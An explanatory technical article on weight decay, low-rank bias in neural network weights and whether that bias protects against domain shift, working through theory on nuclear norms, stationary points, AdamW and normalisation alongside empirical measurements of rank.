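# Does L2 regularisation prevent failure under domain shift? Weight decay, low-rank networks and explicit subspace constraints

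## What are weight decay, rank and domain shift, and why might they be connected?

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks in which every weight shrinks by a small fraction at each training step. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, a weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it away from zero.

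Domain shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data a network handles later. For example, a model that learned to read scans from one hospital may do worse on scans from another. Researchers call this later data out-of-distribution (OOD).

Weight decay and domain shift may be connected through rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix passes on. Under some conditions, stronger decay produces matrices of lower rank, and a lower-rank network might have less capacity to fit the quirks of its training data. If so, ordinary weight decay already gives some protection against domain shift, and engineers would gain little by explicitly restricting a network to chosen directions.

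### The penalty and the update

L2 regularisation adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Write θ for the list of all the weights and L(θ) for the loss. Training then minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of squares and λ, the decay coefficient, sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay changes the update rule instead. Plain gradient descent subtracts from the weights the gradient ∇L(θ), the slope of the loss, times a small learning rate η. With weight decay, the weights are also multiplied by a factor slightly below one:

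θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η ∇L(θ)

For plain gradient descent, weight decay and L2 regularisation are the same. The gradient of the penalty term is λθ, so one step on the penalised loss gives θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ), and collecting the terms in θ gives the update above. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, point out that changing the learning rate under an L2 penalty therefore also changes how fast the weights shrink.

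Weight decay shrinks each weight only slightly per step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for training large language models. At a constant learning rate of 0.001, this multiplies each weight by 0.9999 per step. After 10,000 steps, a weight that received no gradient from the data would have shrunk to about 37% of its starting value.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's past size. An L2 penalty adds λθ to the gradient, and Adam divides that term too, so weights with large gradients shrink less. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, divides only the loss gradient and subtracts ηλθ separately, which shrinks every weight by the same proportion. Common software libraries implemented the L2 penalty but labelled it "weight decay", so an experiment that reports using Adam with weight decay may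 have used either method.

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, describe the classical role of weight decay as a static penalty that restricts which functions a network can represent, whereas practitioners now routinely credit it with stabilising training. The reasoning about domain shift relies on the classical role.

### Singular values, rank and two norms

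The matrix diag(4, 1) has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (4x₁, x₂), so it stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and the perpendicular direction by 1. These stretching factors are its singular values. Every matrix has singular values, though for most matrices the corresponding directions don't line up with the coordinate axes.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is 2 here. The matrix diag(4, 0) has rank 1, and its output does not depend on x₂.

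Rank counts nonzero singular values regardless of their size, so diag(4, 0.01) also has rank 2, although it passes on almost nothing of x₂. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous version. For diag(4, 1), dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread, is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, about 1.65. For diag(4, 0.01) it is about 1.02, which reflects the near loss of x₂ much better than 2 does.

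The Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm both measure the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values. Here it is √(16 + 1) ≈ 4.12. An L2 penalty on a matrix penalises the square of this norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which here is 5.

| Matrix | Rank | Effective rank | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
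|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | 2 | 1.65 | 4.12 | 5.00 |
| diag(3.6, 0.9) | 2 | 1.65 | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| diag(4.12, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| diag(2.92, 2.92) | 2 | 2.00 | 4.12 | 5.83 |

Shrinking diag(4, 1) by 10% gives diag(3.6, 0.9), which has the same effective rank. Roy and Vetterli prove that rescaling a matrix never changes its effective rank, and Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) stress in *Spectral Weight Decay* that the decay step by itself only rescales a matrix. The L2 penalty doesn't favour low rank either, since it is the same for all three matrices with a Frobenius norm of 4.12, while the nuclear norm is smallest for the one with the lowest rank.

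It is not obvious why weight decay should lower rank. The best-known explanation concerns layers that multiply two weight matrices, where L2 penalties on the two matrices amount to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

### Four kinds of domain shift

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes a model's error after a shift as its error before the shift plus a term for the error added by the change in distribution. Without an assumption that ties the new distribution to the old one, nothing limits that term, so a model can be correct on every training example and arbitrary on the new data. A claim that a method prevents failure under domain shift must therefore specify the kind of shift. This section distinguishes four kinds.

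New input directions are directions in which the training inputs never varied. Suppose a network is trained on greyscale photographs stored in a colour format. The red, green and blue values of each pixel are always equal, so the network never sees red differ from green. If it is then given colour photographs, those values differ, and the inputs vary in new directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a mathematical version of this case, in which all the training inputs lie on a linear subspace of the input space and small perturbations move an input off it.

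In a milder kind of domain shift, the inputs vary along the same directions as before but by different amounts, and the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night, when brightness and contrast are different. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) studies linear models in which only the covariance matrix of the inputs changes.

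The usual term for this, covariate shift, often covers new input directions as well. But the training data contain at least some evidence about a direction with little variance, and none about a direction that never appeared.

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in training but not afterwards. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a training set that contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. A network can classify every shape in it by colour alone, but would then mistake a blue square for a heart. In Zhao's toy model, the label is always the sign of a core feature, while a second feature agrees with the label with probability p, which depends on the environment. A classifier that follows only the second feature has accuracy p, so it is 95% accurate in an environment where p is 0.95 and 10% accurate in one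 where p is 0.1.

When the relation between input and label changes, the right answer for a given input is different, even though the inputs may look exactly as they did before. A bank's loan applicants might resemble last year's in every recorded respect while a recession alters who repays. Patil and colleagues call this regression shift, and in their linear setting the coefficients that link input to label change. This differs from a failing cue. In the shapes example, a model could have learned to look at the shape, a rule that works both before and after the shift. The bank had no such rule to learn, because even the best possible predictor for last year's data is wrong this year.

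Real shifts are often mixtures. A hospital with a new scanner may also have different patients.

### Explicit subspace constraints

An explicit subspace constraint confines weights, weight updates or activations (the numbers that pass between layers) to chosen directions, or removes chosen directions from them. For example, a constraint that removes the second direction from diag(4, 1) immediately turns it into diag(4, 0), and the second entry stays at 0 even if a nonzero value would fit the data better. Weight decay would shrink the 1 gradually, and fitting the data could counteract the shrinkage.

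Andriianov and colleagues give TRP as an example of a constraint on weights. It periodically replaces each weight matrix with a copy that keeps the largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. For updates, they give NuMuon, which limits the nuclear norm of each update and so pushes it towards low rank. NuMuon fits the definition loosely, since nobody picks the directions in advance. For activations, Melamed and colleagues point to defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny deliberate changes that cause a network to make mistakes. These defences project each input back onto the surface where the training data lie before the network processes it.

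### The argument that decay is enough, and the rival view

The case for relying on weight decay has three steps.

Weight decay removes weights that the data do not support. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 2. Training sets w₁ to 2 but does not affect w₂, because x₂ is zero. If w₂ starts at 0.7, it stays there, and the model later answers 2.7 for the input (1, 1). With a very small decay, w₂ shrinks to zero while w₁ stays close to 2, so the answer is about 2. Krogh and Hertz (1991) proved the general result for linear networks in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. The data have no effect on components of the weights outside the span of the training inputs, so these components stay constant without decay and shrink exponentially with it. As the decay strength λ approaches zero, training ends at the minimum-norm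 solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the solutions that fit the data.

Small weights make a network less sensitive to changes in its input. A layer with the matrix diag(4, 1) can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most 4, its largest singular value. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the standard upper bound on a whole network's sensitivity, which is the product of the layers' largest singular values, provided the non-linear functions between layers do not themselves magnify differences. Three layers that each have a largest singular value of 4 can magnify a difference by at most 64, and halving each value lowers the bound to 8. Since a matrix's largest singular value can't exceed its Frobenius norm, limiting the sum of the squared weights also limits this bound. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation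 Learning* (2026) names weight decay as one way to keep overall sensitivity small. A shift that changes the inputs slightly should then change the outputs only slightly.

Low rank, in turn, leaves fewer directions for domain-specific detail. A layer of rank 10 passes on ten independent combinations of its inputs and discards the rest. If training uses those ten for the strongest patterns in the data, and if those patterns are the ones that different domains share, then the layer has no capacity left for the peculiarities of one hospital's scanner. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that higher decay coefficients reduced the rank of the weight matrices more, and links the benefit of decay for generalisation to this effect. Generalisation there means performance on new data in general, so extending the result to shifted data is an inference.

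By this reasoning, an explicit subspace constraint looks redundant, because weight decay has already removed the directions that the constraint would remove.

On the rival view, weight decay does not target spurious cues, because the sum of squared weights does not depend on which directions will matter once the data change. The training data alone determine which weights survive, and they fully support a spurious cue, so the first step of the argument gives no reason to expect weight decay to remove it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that an L2 penalty favours models that spread weight evenly over many features. If a core feature and a cue are identical throughout training, the minimum-norm solution for a linear model puts half the weight on each. When the cue later flips its sign, their contributions cancel and the output is zero.

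People who hold this view can also cite results on ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. Patil and colleagues prove that under some shifts the best λ is negative, so rewarding large weights works better than penalising them. Krogh and Hertz showed that the minimum-norm solution is the best choice on average for a linear network, but they conceded that no general proof was possible for non-linear networks and appealed to Ockham's preference for simplicity.

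The rival view is that a subspace constraint is useful because it can encode information from outside the training set. For example, an engineer who knows that colour will stop correlating with shape can remove the colour direction. Weight decay cannot encode that knowledge, because its single coefficient applies equally to every direction.

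## Why would penalising squared weights favour low-rank solutions?

In linear regression with a single weight matrix, an L2 penalty never lowers the rank of the solution. The decay step multiplies all singular values by the same factor. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) works through a simple case in which a linear model with weight matrix W has to reproduce a target matrix S. The loss is half the squared error, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the best W is S/(1 + λ). If S is diag(4, 1) and λ is 1.5, training ends at diag(1.6, 0.4). The second value is still a quarter of the first, and no finite λ brings it to zero. If the inputs varied less in some directions, the penalty would shrink the weights on those directions more, but still not to zero.

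Andriianov and colleagues change the penalty to get low rank from a single matrix. Their spectral weight decay penalises the nuclear norm, which subtracts the same amount from every singular value instead of shrinking each by the same percentage. Taking 0.1 off both values of diag(4, 1) gives diag(3.9, 0.9) and lowers the effective rank from 1.65 to 1.62. Further steps bring the small value close to zero long before the large one. Ordinary weight decay can have a similar effect, but only in combination with the network's architecture or the way training builds up the weights.

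### Two matrices multiplied together

Suppose a model computes ABx instead of Wx, and the L2 penalty applies to A and B separately. Only the product W = AB affects the output, so if A and B have large enough dimensions, the model can represent the same functions as before, but the penalty for each W is different.

In the simplest case, a single number w is written as a product ab, and the penalty is (a² + b²)/2. For w = 4, the penalty is 8.5 if a = 4 and b = 1, but only 4 if a = b = 2. In general, (a² + b²)/2 is at least |ab|, with equality when a and b have the same size. The smallest possible penalty for a given w is therefore |w|, whereas penalising w directly gives w²/2.

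For matrices, the same thing happens to each singular value. Write W as USVᵀ, where S is diagonal and holds the singular values, and U and V only rotate or reflect. The cheapest factors split every singular value evenly: A = U√S and B = √S Vᵀ. The squared Frobenius norm of each factor is then the sum of the singular values of W. No other choice costs less, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖W‖∗ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm and the other norms are Frobenius norms. Therefore

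min ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = ‖W‖∗, over all A and B with AB = W.

For diag(4, 1), the smallest penalty on the factors is 5, reached when A = B = diag(2, 1). (Choosing A = diag(4, 1) and B as the identity matrix gives 9.5.) The rank-one matrix diag(4.12, 0) has the same Frobenius norm, but its smallest penalty is only about 4.12. A direct L2 penalty on W is 8.5 for both matrices.

The two-matrix model also reaches a different solution in the regression example, diag(2.5, 0), with the same target diag(4, 1) and λ = 1.5. Kobayashi and colleagues show that each singular value drops by λ, or to zero if it starts below λ.

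Suppose that both factors have the value a in a direction with target strength s. The data pull a upwards with force (s − a²)a, where the factor a outside the brackets appears because a change in one matrix reaches the output only through the other. Decay pulls a back with force λa. The net force is (s − λ − a²)a, so if s is larger than λ, a² settles at s − λ. If s is smaller than λ, the net force is negative for every positive a, so a shrinks to zero and the product loses that direction. In the single-matrix model, the data pull on a weight near zero with almost the full force s, while the pull of decay fades as the weight shrinks, so decay makes the weight smaller but never reduces it to zero.

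In this model, s measures how strongly an input direction correlates with an output direction in the training data. The penalty therefore removes the weakest correlations, regardless of whether they would hold after a domain shift.

All of this depends on training actually finding the cheapest factors. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that it does so at any stationary point, meaning any setting of the weights where the penalised loss has zero gradient. Write G for the negative gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to W. At a stationary point the data's pull on each factor balances the decay:

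λA = GBᵀ and λB = AᵀG.

If we multiply the left equation by Aᵀ from the left and the right equation by Bᵀ from the right, both right-hand sides become AᵀGBᵀ, so AᵀA = BBᵀ. Factors with this property are called balanced, and half the sum of their squared norms equals the nuclear norm of their product. Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the local minima of the two penalised losses match among matrices whose rank the factors can reach.

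Large models rarely reach a stationary point in training, so it matters how early the balance appears. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the gradient of the data loss changes AᵀA and BBᵀ by the same amount. Only weight decay therefore changes their difference, which shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) as long as the weights stay bounded. For gradient descent with learning rate 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the difference would fall to 1% of its starting value in about 23,000 steps.

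### Deeper products and attention

With more matrices in the product, the preference for low rank gets stronger. To build a number w from L factors, it is cheapest to make them all equal in size, at |w|^(1/L) each. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, state the matrix version. If the hidden layers are at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, the lowest possible value of half the summed squared norms is

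(L/2) (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the product. As L grows, each non-zero σ^(2/L) approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank. The table gives the cost of the two example matrices.

| Layers | Cost of diag(4, 1) | Cost of diag(4.12, 0) | Extra cost of rank two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 0% |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.12 | 21% |
| 3 | 5.28 | 3.86 | 37% |
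| 4 | 6.00 | 4.06 | 48% |
| 10 | 11.60 | 6.64 | 75% |

Depth also makes the loss of a direction harder to reverse. With L equal factors of size a, fitting the data changes each factor at rate (s − a^L)a^(L−1), while weight decay shrinks it at rate λa. With three or more layers, the first rate is much smaller than the second when a is small enough, however large s is. A direction this small keeps shrinking under gradient flow, so a deep product can lose useful directions as well as useless ones.

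These identities hold only when the matrices are multiplied directly. Most networks apply a non-linear function between them, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so A and B no longer merge into one matrix. Scaling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor still leaves the network's output unchanged, so the penalty favours networks with few active neurons. This also tends to limit rank, but the penalty no longer corresponds exactly to the nuclear norm.

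Attention layers are an important exception. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, these layers move information between tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes). An attention layer gives each pair of tokens a score that determines how much information one token takes from the other. For tokens with vectors eᵢ and eⱼ, the score is the dot product of W_K eᵢ and W_Q eⱼ, where W_K is the key matrix and W_Q the query matrix. This equals eᵢᵀ(W_KᵀW_Q)eⱼ, so the two matrices affect the score only through their product. The value matrix W_V and the projection matrix P, which transform the information being moved, also act only through their product PW_V. Once the factors in each product are balanced, an L2 penalty on the four matrices is therefore equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on the two products. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global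 Minimum* (2025) uses the same equivalence for low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices trained to adapt an existing model.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for balance in the published weights of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The query and key matrices had mostly matching row norms, and half the sum of their squared norms was very close to the nuclear norm of their product. This confirms that the penalty on these weights is nearly a nuclear-norm penalty. It doesn't show that the products have low rank, because two identity matrices are perfectly balanced and their product has full rank. It also doesn't show that decay produced the balance. Without decay, gradient flow leaves the difference between AᵀA and BBᵀ at its starting value, which may already be small if both matrices start with random entries of the same size. How far the rank falls depends on λ,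 and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found near-full-rank attention products at the common setting of 0.1.

### Old gradients fade

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) gives an argument that also applies to single matrices and does not require a particular arrangement of layers. It relies on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of training examples.

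Suppose a layer receives the vector f and outputs z = Wf. The weight in row i and column j affects only the output zᵢ, and its effect is proportional to fⱼ. So the gradient for that weight is δᵢfⱼ, where δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to zᵢ. With δ = (1, 2) and f = (3, 1), the gradient matrix has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). One row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 1. The gradient from any single example has rank at most 1, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B.

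Low-rank steps alone don't produce a low-rank matrix, since thousands of them can add up to full rank. Decay limits how many of them count. Galanti and colleagues write the penalty as λ‖W‖² without the factor ½, so each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Going back n steps from step T gives

W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ W_(T−n) − η(a weighted sum of the last n batch gradients).

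The sum has rank at most nB. The other term fades as n grows, so W_T is close to a matrix of rank nB as soon as n is large enough. If the norm of W settles down during training, the theorem states that W, scaled to norm 1, ends up within a distance ε of a matrix of rank at most

B ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

For a convolutional layer, which applies the same small matrix to many patches of an image, the bound also has to be multiplied by the number of patches.

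The argument depends on weight decay, because without it the old weights never fade. It predicts that rank will be lower with smaller batches, higher learning rates and a larger decay coefficient λ. Galanti and colleagues confirmed all three trends by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on a dataset of small photographs.

At ordinary training settings, however, the bound is too large to limit the rank of any layer of realistic width. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, which are ordinary values for an image classifier, each step multiplies the old weights by 0.9999, so they take about 46,000 steps to fade to 1%. Even with one example per batch, the sum of recent gradients could then have a rank of 46,000, while a matrix with 1,000 rows can't have a rank above 1,000 anyway. The theorem's formula, with ε at 1%, gives a bound of about 53,000 for one example per batch and 6.8 million for a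 batch of 128.

For the bound to fall below 1,000, λ would have to exceed 0.026 with one example per batch, about 50 times the ordinary value. With a batch of 128, it would have to exceed 3.4, and every step would then shrink the existing weights by two thirds. λ has to be this large because each example's gradient counts as a new direction in the bound. The bound falls below the width of the layer only if weight decay removes almost all the contribution of gradients older than the last thousand or so.

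Galanti and colleagues compared the bound with measured ranks in a favourable setting, with a network 10,000 neurons wide, batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.008. Even there, the bound drops below 10,000 only if one accepts an error ε of about 14% or more. Lowering the learning rate during training weakens the bound further. Their ResNet-18 experiments cut the rate tenfold at three points, and each cut makes the contribution of old gradients to the weights last ten times longer.

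The argument correctly predicts that weight decay lowers rank, but it can't explain by how much. In practice, similar examples push the weights in similar directions, so their gradients overlap a great deal and the true rank can be far lower than the bound. But in that case much of the low rank comes from the data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### When training comes to rest

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, do bring in the data, through the training loss. They study stationary points of the penalised loss, where

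λθ = −∇L(θ).

Here the weights are a scaled copy of the data's gradient, so any structure in the gradient carries over to them.

For a deep linear network with a single output, this makes every weight matrix rank one. Each example's gradient is still a product δᵢfⱼ, and the vector δ points the same way for every example because nothing between the layer and the output depends on the input. The sum of these gradients is therefore also rank one. The result is exact but not very surprising, since such a network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, which requires only one direction.

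In a ReLU network δ varies from example to example, because different inputs switch on different neurons. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori therefore prove a weaker result about stable rank, which they define as the Frobenius norm divided by the largest singular value. (Other authors square this ratio.) The stable rank of diag(4, 1) is 1.03, and a matrix with 100 equal singular values has a stable rank of 10. For a network with K layers and training loss L, they show that

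average of 1/(stable rank) over the layers ≥ √λ · L^−(1/4 + 1/(2K)).

The proof starts from the fact that doubling the weights of any one layer doubles the output of a ReLU network. It follows that all layers have the same Frobenius norm at a stationary point, and the penalty keeps this norm small. But a low loss requires large outputs, and for inputs of length 1 or less, the output can't exceed the product of the layers' largest singular values. The network can therefore combine small norms with large outputs only if much of a layer's norm comes from its largest singular value.

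This bound is useful only when the network fits its training data almost perfectly. For example, with three layers and λ = 0.0005, a training loss of 0.01 makes the right-hand side 0.15. The last layer has only one output, so its matrix is a single row with a stable rank of exactly 1. That alone makes the average on the left-hand side at least 1/3, so the bound does not restrict the other two layers. At a loss of 0.0005, the right-hand side is 0.53, and the harmonic mean of the other two layers' stable ranks can be at most about 3.4.

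A network can also have low rank without fitting the data well. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained small networks on 1,000 random inputs with various values of λ. The average of 1/(stable rank) rose with λ even when the networks made many classification errors. If λ is large enough, the only global minimum is the network with all weights zero.

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards better generalization*, conclude that the first weight matrix of a trained two-layer ReLU network has rank at most two, or at most one if λ is constant, as is usual. They assume that training has brought the penalised gradient to zero on every possible batch of a given size, not just on average.

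The proof for constant λ follows from comparing batches that differ in one example. If the gradient of the regularised loss is zero on every batch, swapping one example for another leaves it unchanged, so every example must have the same gradient of the unregularised loss. That gradient must equal −λV, where V is the weight matrix, to cancel the weight decay. A single example's gradient has rank one, so V does too.

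This assumption is much stronger than it looks. The gradient from an example with input x is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of x. If V is a multiple of that gradient for every example, then either all the training inputs lie along one line or V is zero. Chen and colleagues also prove an approximate version: if every batch gradient has a norm of at most ε, then V lies within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix. They report that batch gradients were small in their experiments. But for B = 16 and λ = 0.0005, the factor 2B/λ is 64,000, so the bound can be large even when the gradients are small. If two training inputs are perpendicular, the bound is always at least about 71% of the norm of V. The theorem therefore can't explain low rank in networks trained on varied data, which Chen and colleagues observed in their experiments.

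*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes the settings of several proofs in this area as idealised. Each result above uses a different idealisation.

| Result | Loss | Optimiser | Network | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm of a product (Kobayashi and colleagues) | Any differentiable loss | Gradient flow with an L2 penalty | Two matrices with nothing between them | Bounded weights for early balance; a local minimum for matching solutions |
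| Deep product (Ledent and colleagues) | No assumption | No assumption | L matrices with nothing between them; wide hidden layers | Training must find the cheapest factors |
| Fading gradients (Galanti and colleagues) | Any differentiable loss | SGD with a constant learning rate | Any depth, most kinds of layer | The norm of each matrix settles |
| Stable rank (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori) | Logistic loss, two classes | Any that reaches a stationary point of the penalised loss | At least two layers; ReLU or similar | A stationary point other than zero |
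| Rank two (Chen and colleagues) | Squared error | SGD with an L2 penalty | Two layers, ReLU | Near-zero gradient on every batch |

### What AdamW changes

None of these theorems covers AdamW, the usual optimiser for large language models. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) show that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions (the KKT conditions) for minimising the unpenalised loss with no weight exceeding 1/λ in size. They assume that every step uses the full training set, that the learning rate never increases but has an infinite sum over all steps, and that the running average of the gradient has a memory no longer than that of the running average of its square.

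The reason is that AdamW divides each weight's gradient g by roughly |g| near convergence, which leaves only the sign. A weight w then stays constant only if its gradient is zero or if λw cancels the sign, which requires w to be 1/λ or −1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, the limit on the size of each weight is 10. In the language models that Kobayashi and colleagues trained, the weights started with a standard deviation of 0.02. If no weight gets near 10, the limit has no effect, and the final point is a stationary point of the ordinary loss. Even when the limit has an effect, it doesn't favour low rank. The matrix with rows (10, 10) and (10, 10) has rank 1 and the one with rows (10, 10) and (10, −10) has rank 2, but both are exactly at the limit.

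Kobayashi and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they include the tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to |g| to avoid dividing by zero. Xie and Li leave it out. With the constant included, weights far below the limit end up where an L2 penalty of strength λ times the constant would put them. Low-rank solutions are therefore possible in principle, but for λ = 0.1 the equivalent L2 coefficient is only 10⁻⁹. In the regression example, a penalty that weak would remove only singular values below 10⁻⁹.

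Yet Kobayashi and colleagues found that stronger decay lowered the rank of attention products under AdamW. This is probably because real training uses small batches and stops before it converges. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so the number that Adam divides by stays well above zero even when the average gradient is tiny. If that number is r for a given weight, decay acts like an L2 penalty of strength λr on that weight. If r were the same for every weight, the nuclear-norm result would hold again. But r differs between weights, so the penalty, unlike the singular values, depends on the coordinate axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies this dependence and contrasts it with the low-rank bias of gradient flow.

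For this noisy regime, Kobayashi and colleagues prove that under SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and decoupled decay, the factors approach balance exponentially until noise stops them. They offer this as an approximation to AdamW, but it omits Adam's division. That division also undermines the fading-gradient argument, because it can raise a gradient's rank. For example, if a rank-one gradient has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and Adam divides their entries by (1, 2) and (1, 1), the result has the rows (1, 0.5) and (1, 1) and therefore rank 2.

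Weight decay also has a different effect under Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. According to *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), it corresponds to a cap of 1/λ on the largest singular value. This cap doesn't favour low rank, because diag(10, 10) and diag(10, 0) have the same largest singular value.

### What normalisation layers change

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If one directly follows a weight matrix, doubling the matrix has no effect on the output, because the normaliser divides the factor out. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) points out that an L2 penalty on such a matrix does not meaningfully constrain what the network computes. It mainly changes the effective learning rate, since a step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long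 one. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites a proof by Li and Arora that an exponentially growing learning rate can entirely replace weight decay in layers followed by normalisation.

The stationary-point analysis doesn't apply when scaling a matrix never changes the unpenalised loss. The gradient of that loss is then perpendicular to the matrix, so it can't cancel weight decay's pull towards zero. The penalised loss therefore has no stationary point other than zero, where the normaliser would divide by zero.

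The fading-gradient argument fares better. Each SGD step is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras it adds η²|g|² to their squared length, where |g| is the length of the gradient. Decay, in the convention with the factor ½, removes about 2ηλ|w|². The two balance when

|w| = √(η/(2λ)) · |g|,

which is the formula that *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives for the equilibrium size of the weights. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step then turns the weights by about 1%. A settled norm is what Galanti and colleagues need to assume, and their theorem concerns only the direction of the weight matrix, which is all that matters in front of a normaliser. Normalisation does nothing to tighten their bound, though.

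A network usually has some layers that are followed by a normaliser and some that are not. *FixNorm* (2021) notes that the last layer of a classifier typically has no normaliser after it, so decay does restrict the function there. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that, in three-layer networks, decay shrank the two normalised layers much more than the last one. In GPT-style transformers the normaliser comes before the attention layer, so the size of the query-key product still affects the scores, and the nuclear-norm argument can apply. Normalising the queries and keys themselves instead puts a normaliser between W_K and W_Q, so the scores no longer depend on the two matrices only through their product.

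## How low is the rank of networks trained in practice?

The theorems predict that stronger weight decay lowers rank, but not how low the rank will be in a realistic network. Galanti and colleagues measured rank in image classifiers, varying the batch size, the learning rate or λ in each experiment and keeping the other two fixed. The trends they found in ResNet-18 also appeared in VGG-16 (an older image network), fully connected networks and a small vision transformer. When λ was 0, batch size and learning rate had almost no effect on rank, so they seem to matter only in combination with weight decay, as the theorem implies.

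To estimate the rank, Galanti and colleagues divided each matrix by its norm and counted the singular values above 0.001, or above 0.04 in one set of experiments with VGG-16. The threshold matters because the singular values changed gradually. Smaller batches increased the large values and decreased the small ones, while the number in each group stayed about the same. A lower count therefore means that more of the small values fell below the threshold, not that they reached zero.

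They also tested whether lower-rank networks are more accurate on new data from the same distribution. They trained ResNet-18 with different batch sizes and chose λ and the learning rate so that every network fitted its training data perfectly. Test accuracy rose steadily as batch size and rank fell. But smaller batches also make the gradients noisier, which could improve accuracy even if rank had no effect. In an earlier version of the same work, *SGD and Weight Decay Provably Induce a Low-Rank Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2023) conclude that good generalisation doesn't require low rank and that lower rank goes with only a marginal improvement.

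### Four measures that can disagree

Other studies use different measures of rank, such as the pseudo-rank, which is the share of the singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of their sum. The table shows four measures for three invented matrices with 100 singular values each. It uses the squared version of stable rank.

| Singular values | Count above 0.001 | Pseudo-rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
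|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal to 1 | 100 | 95% | 100 | 100 |
| One equal to 10, 99 equal to 1 | 100 | 95% | 88 | 2 |
| 50 equal to 1, 50 equal to 0.01 | 100 | 48% | 53 | 50 |

The second matrix has a stable rank of 2 even though it transmits all 100 directions. Andriianov and colleagues prefer effective rank for this reason. In one of their language models, quality fell only a little when they reduced each matrix to its effective rank, but it fell sharply when they went further.

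### Attention layers in language models

The nuclear-norm argument applies most directly to attention layers, so they should show the effect of decay clearly. Kobayashi and colleagues used AdamW to train transformers with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and varied λ only in the attention layers. Stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both the query-key product and the value-projection product. Even the common setting of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. They found the same pattern in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

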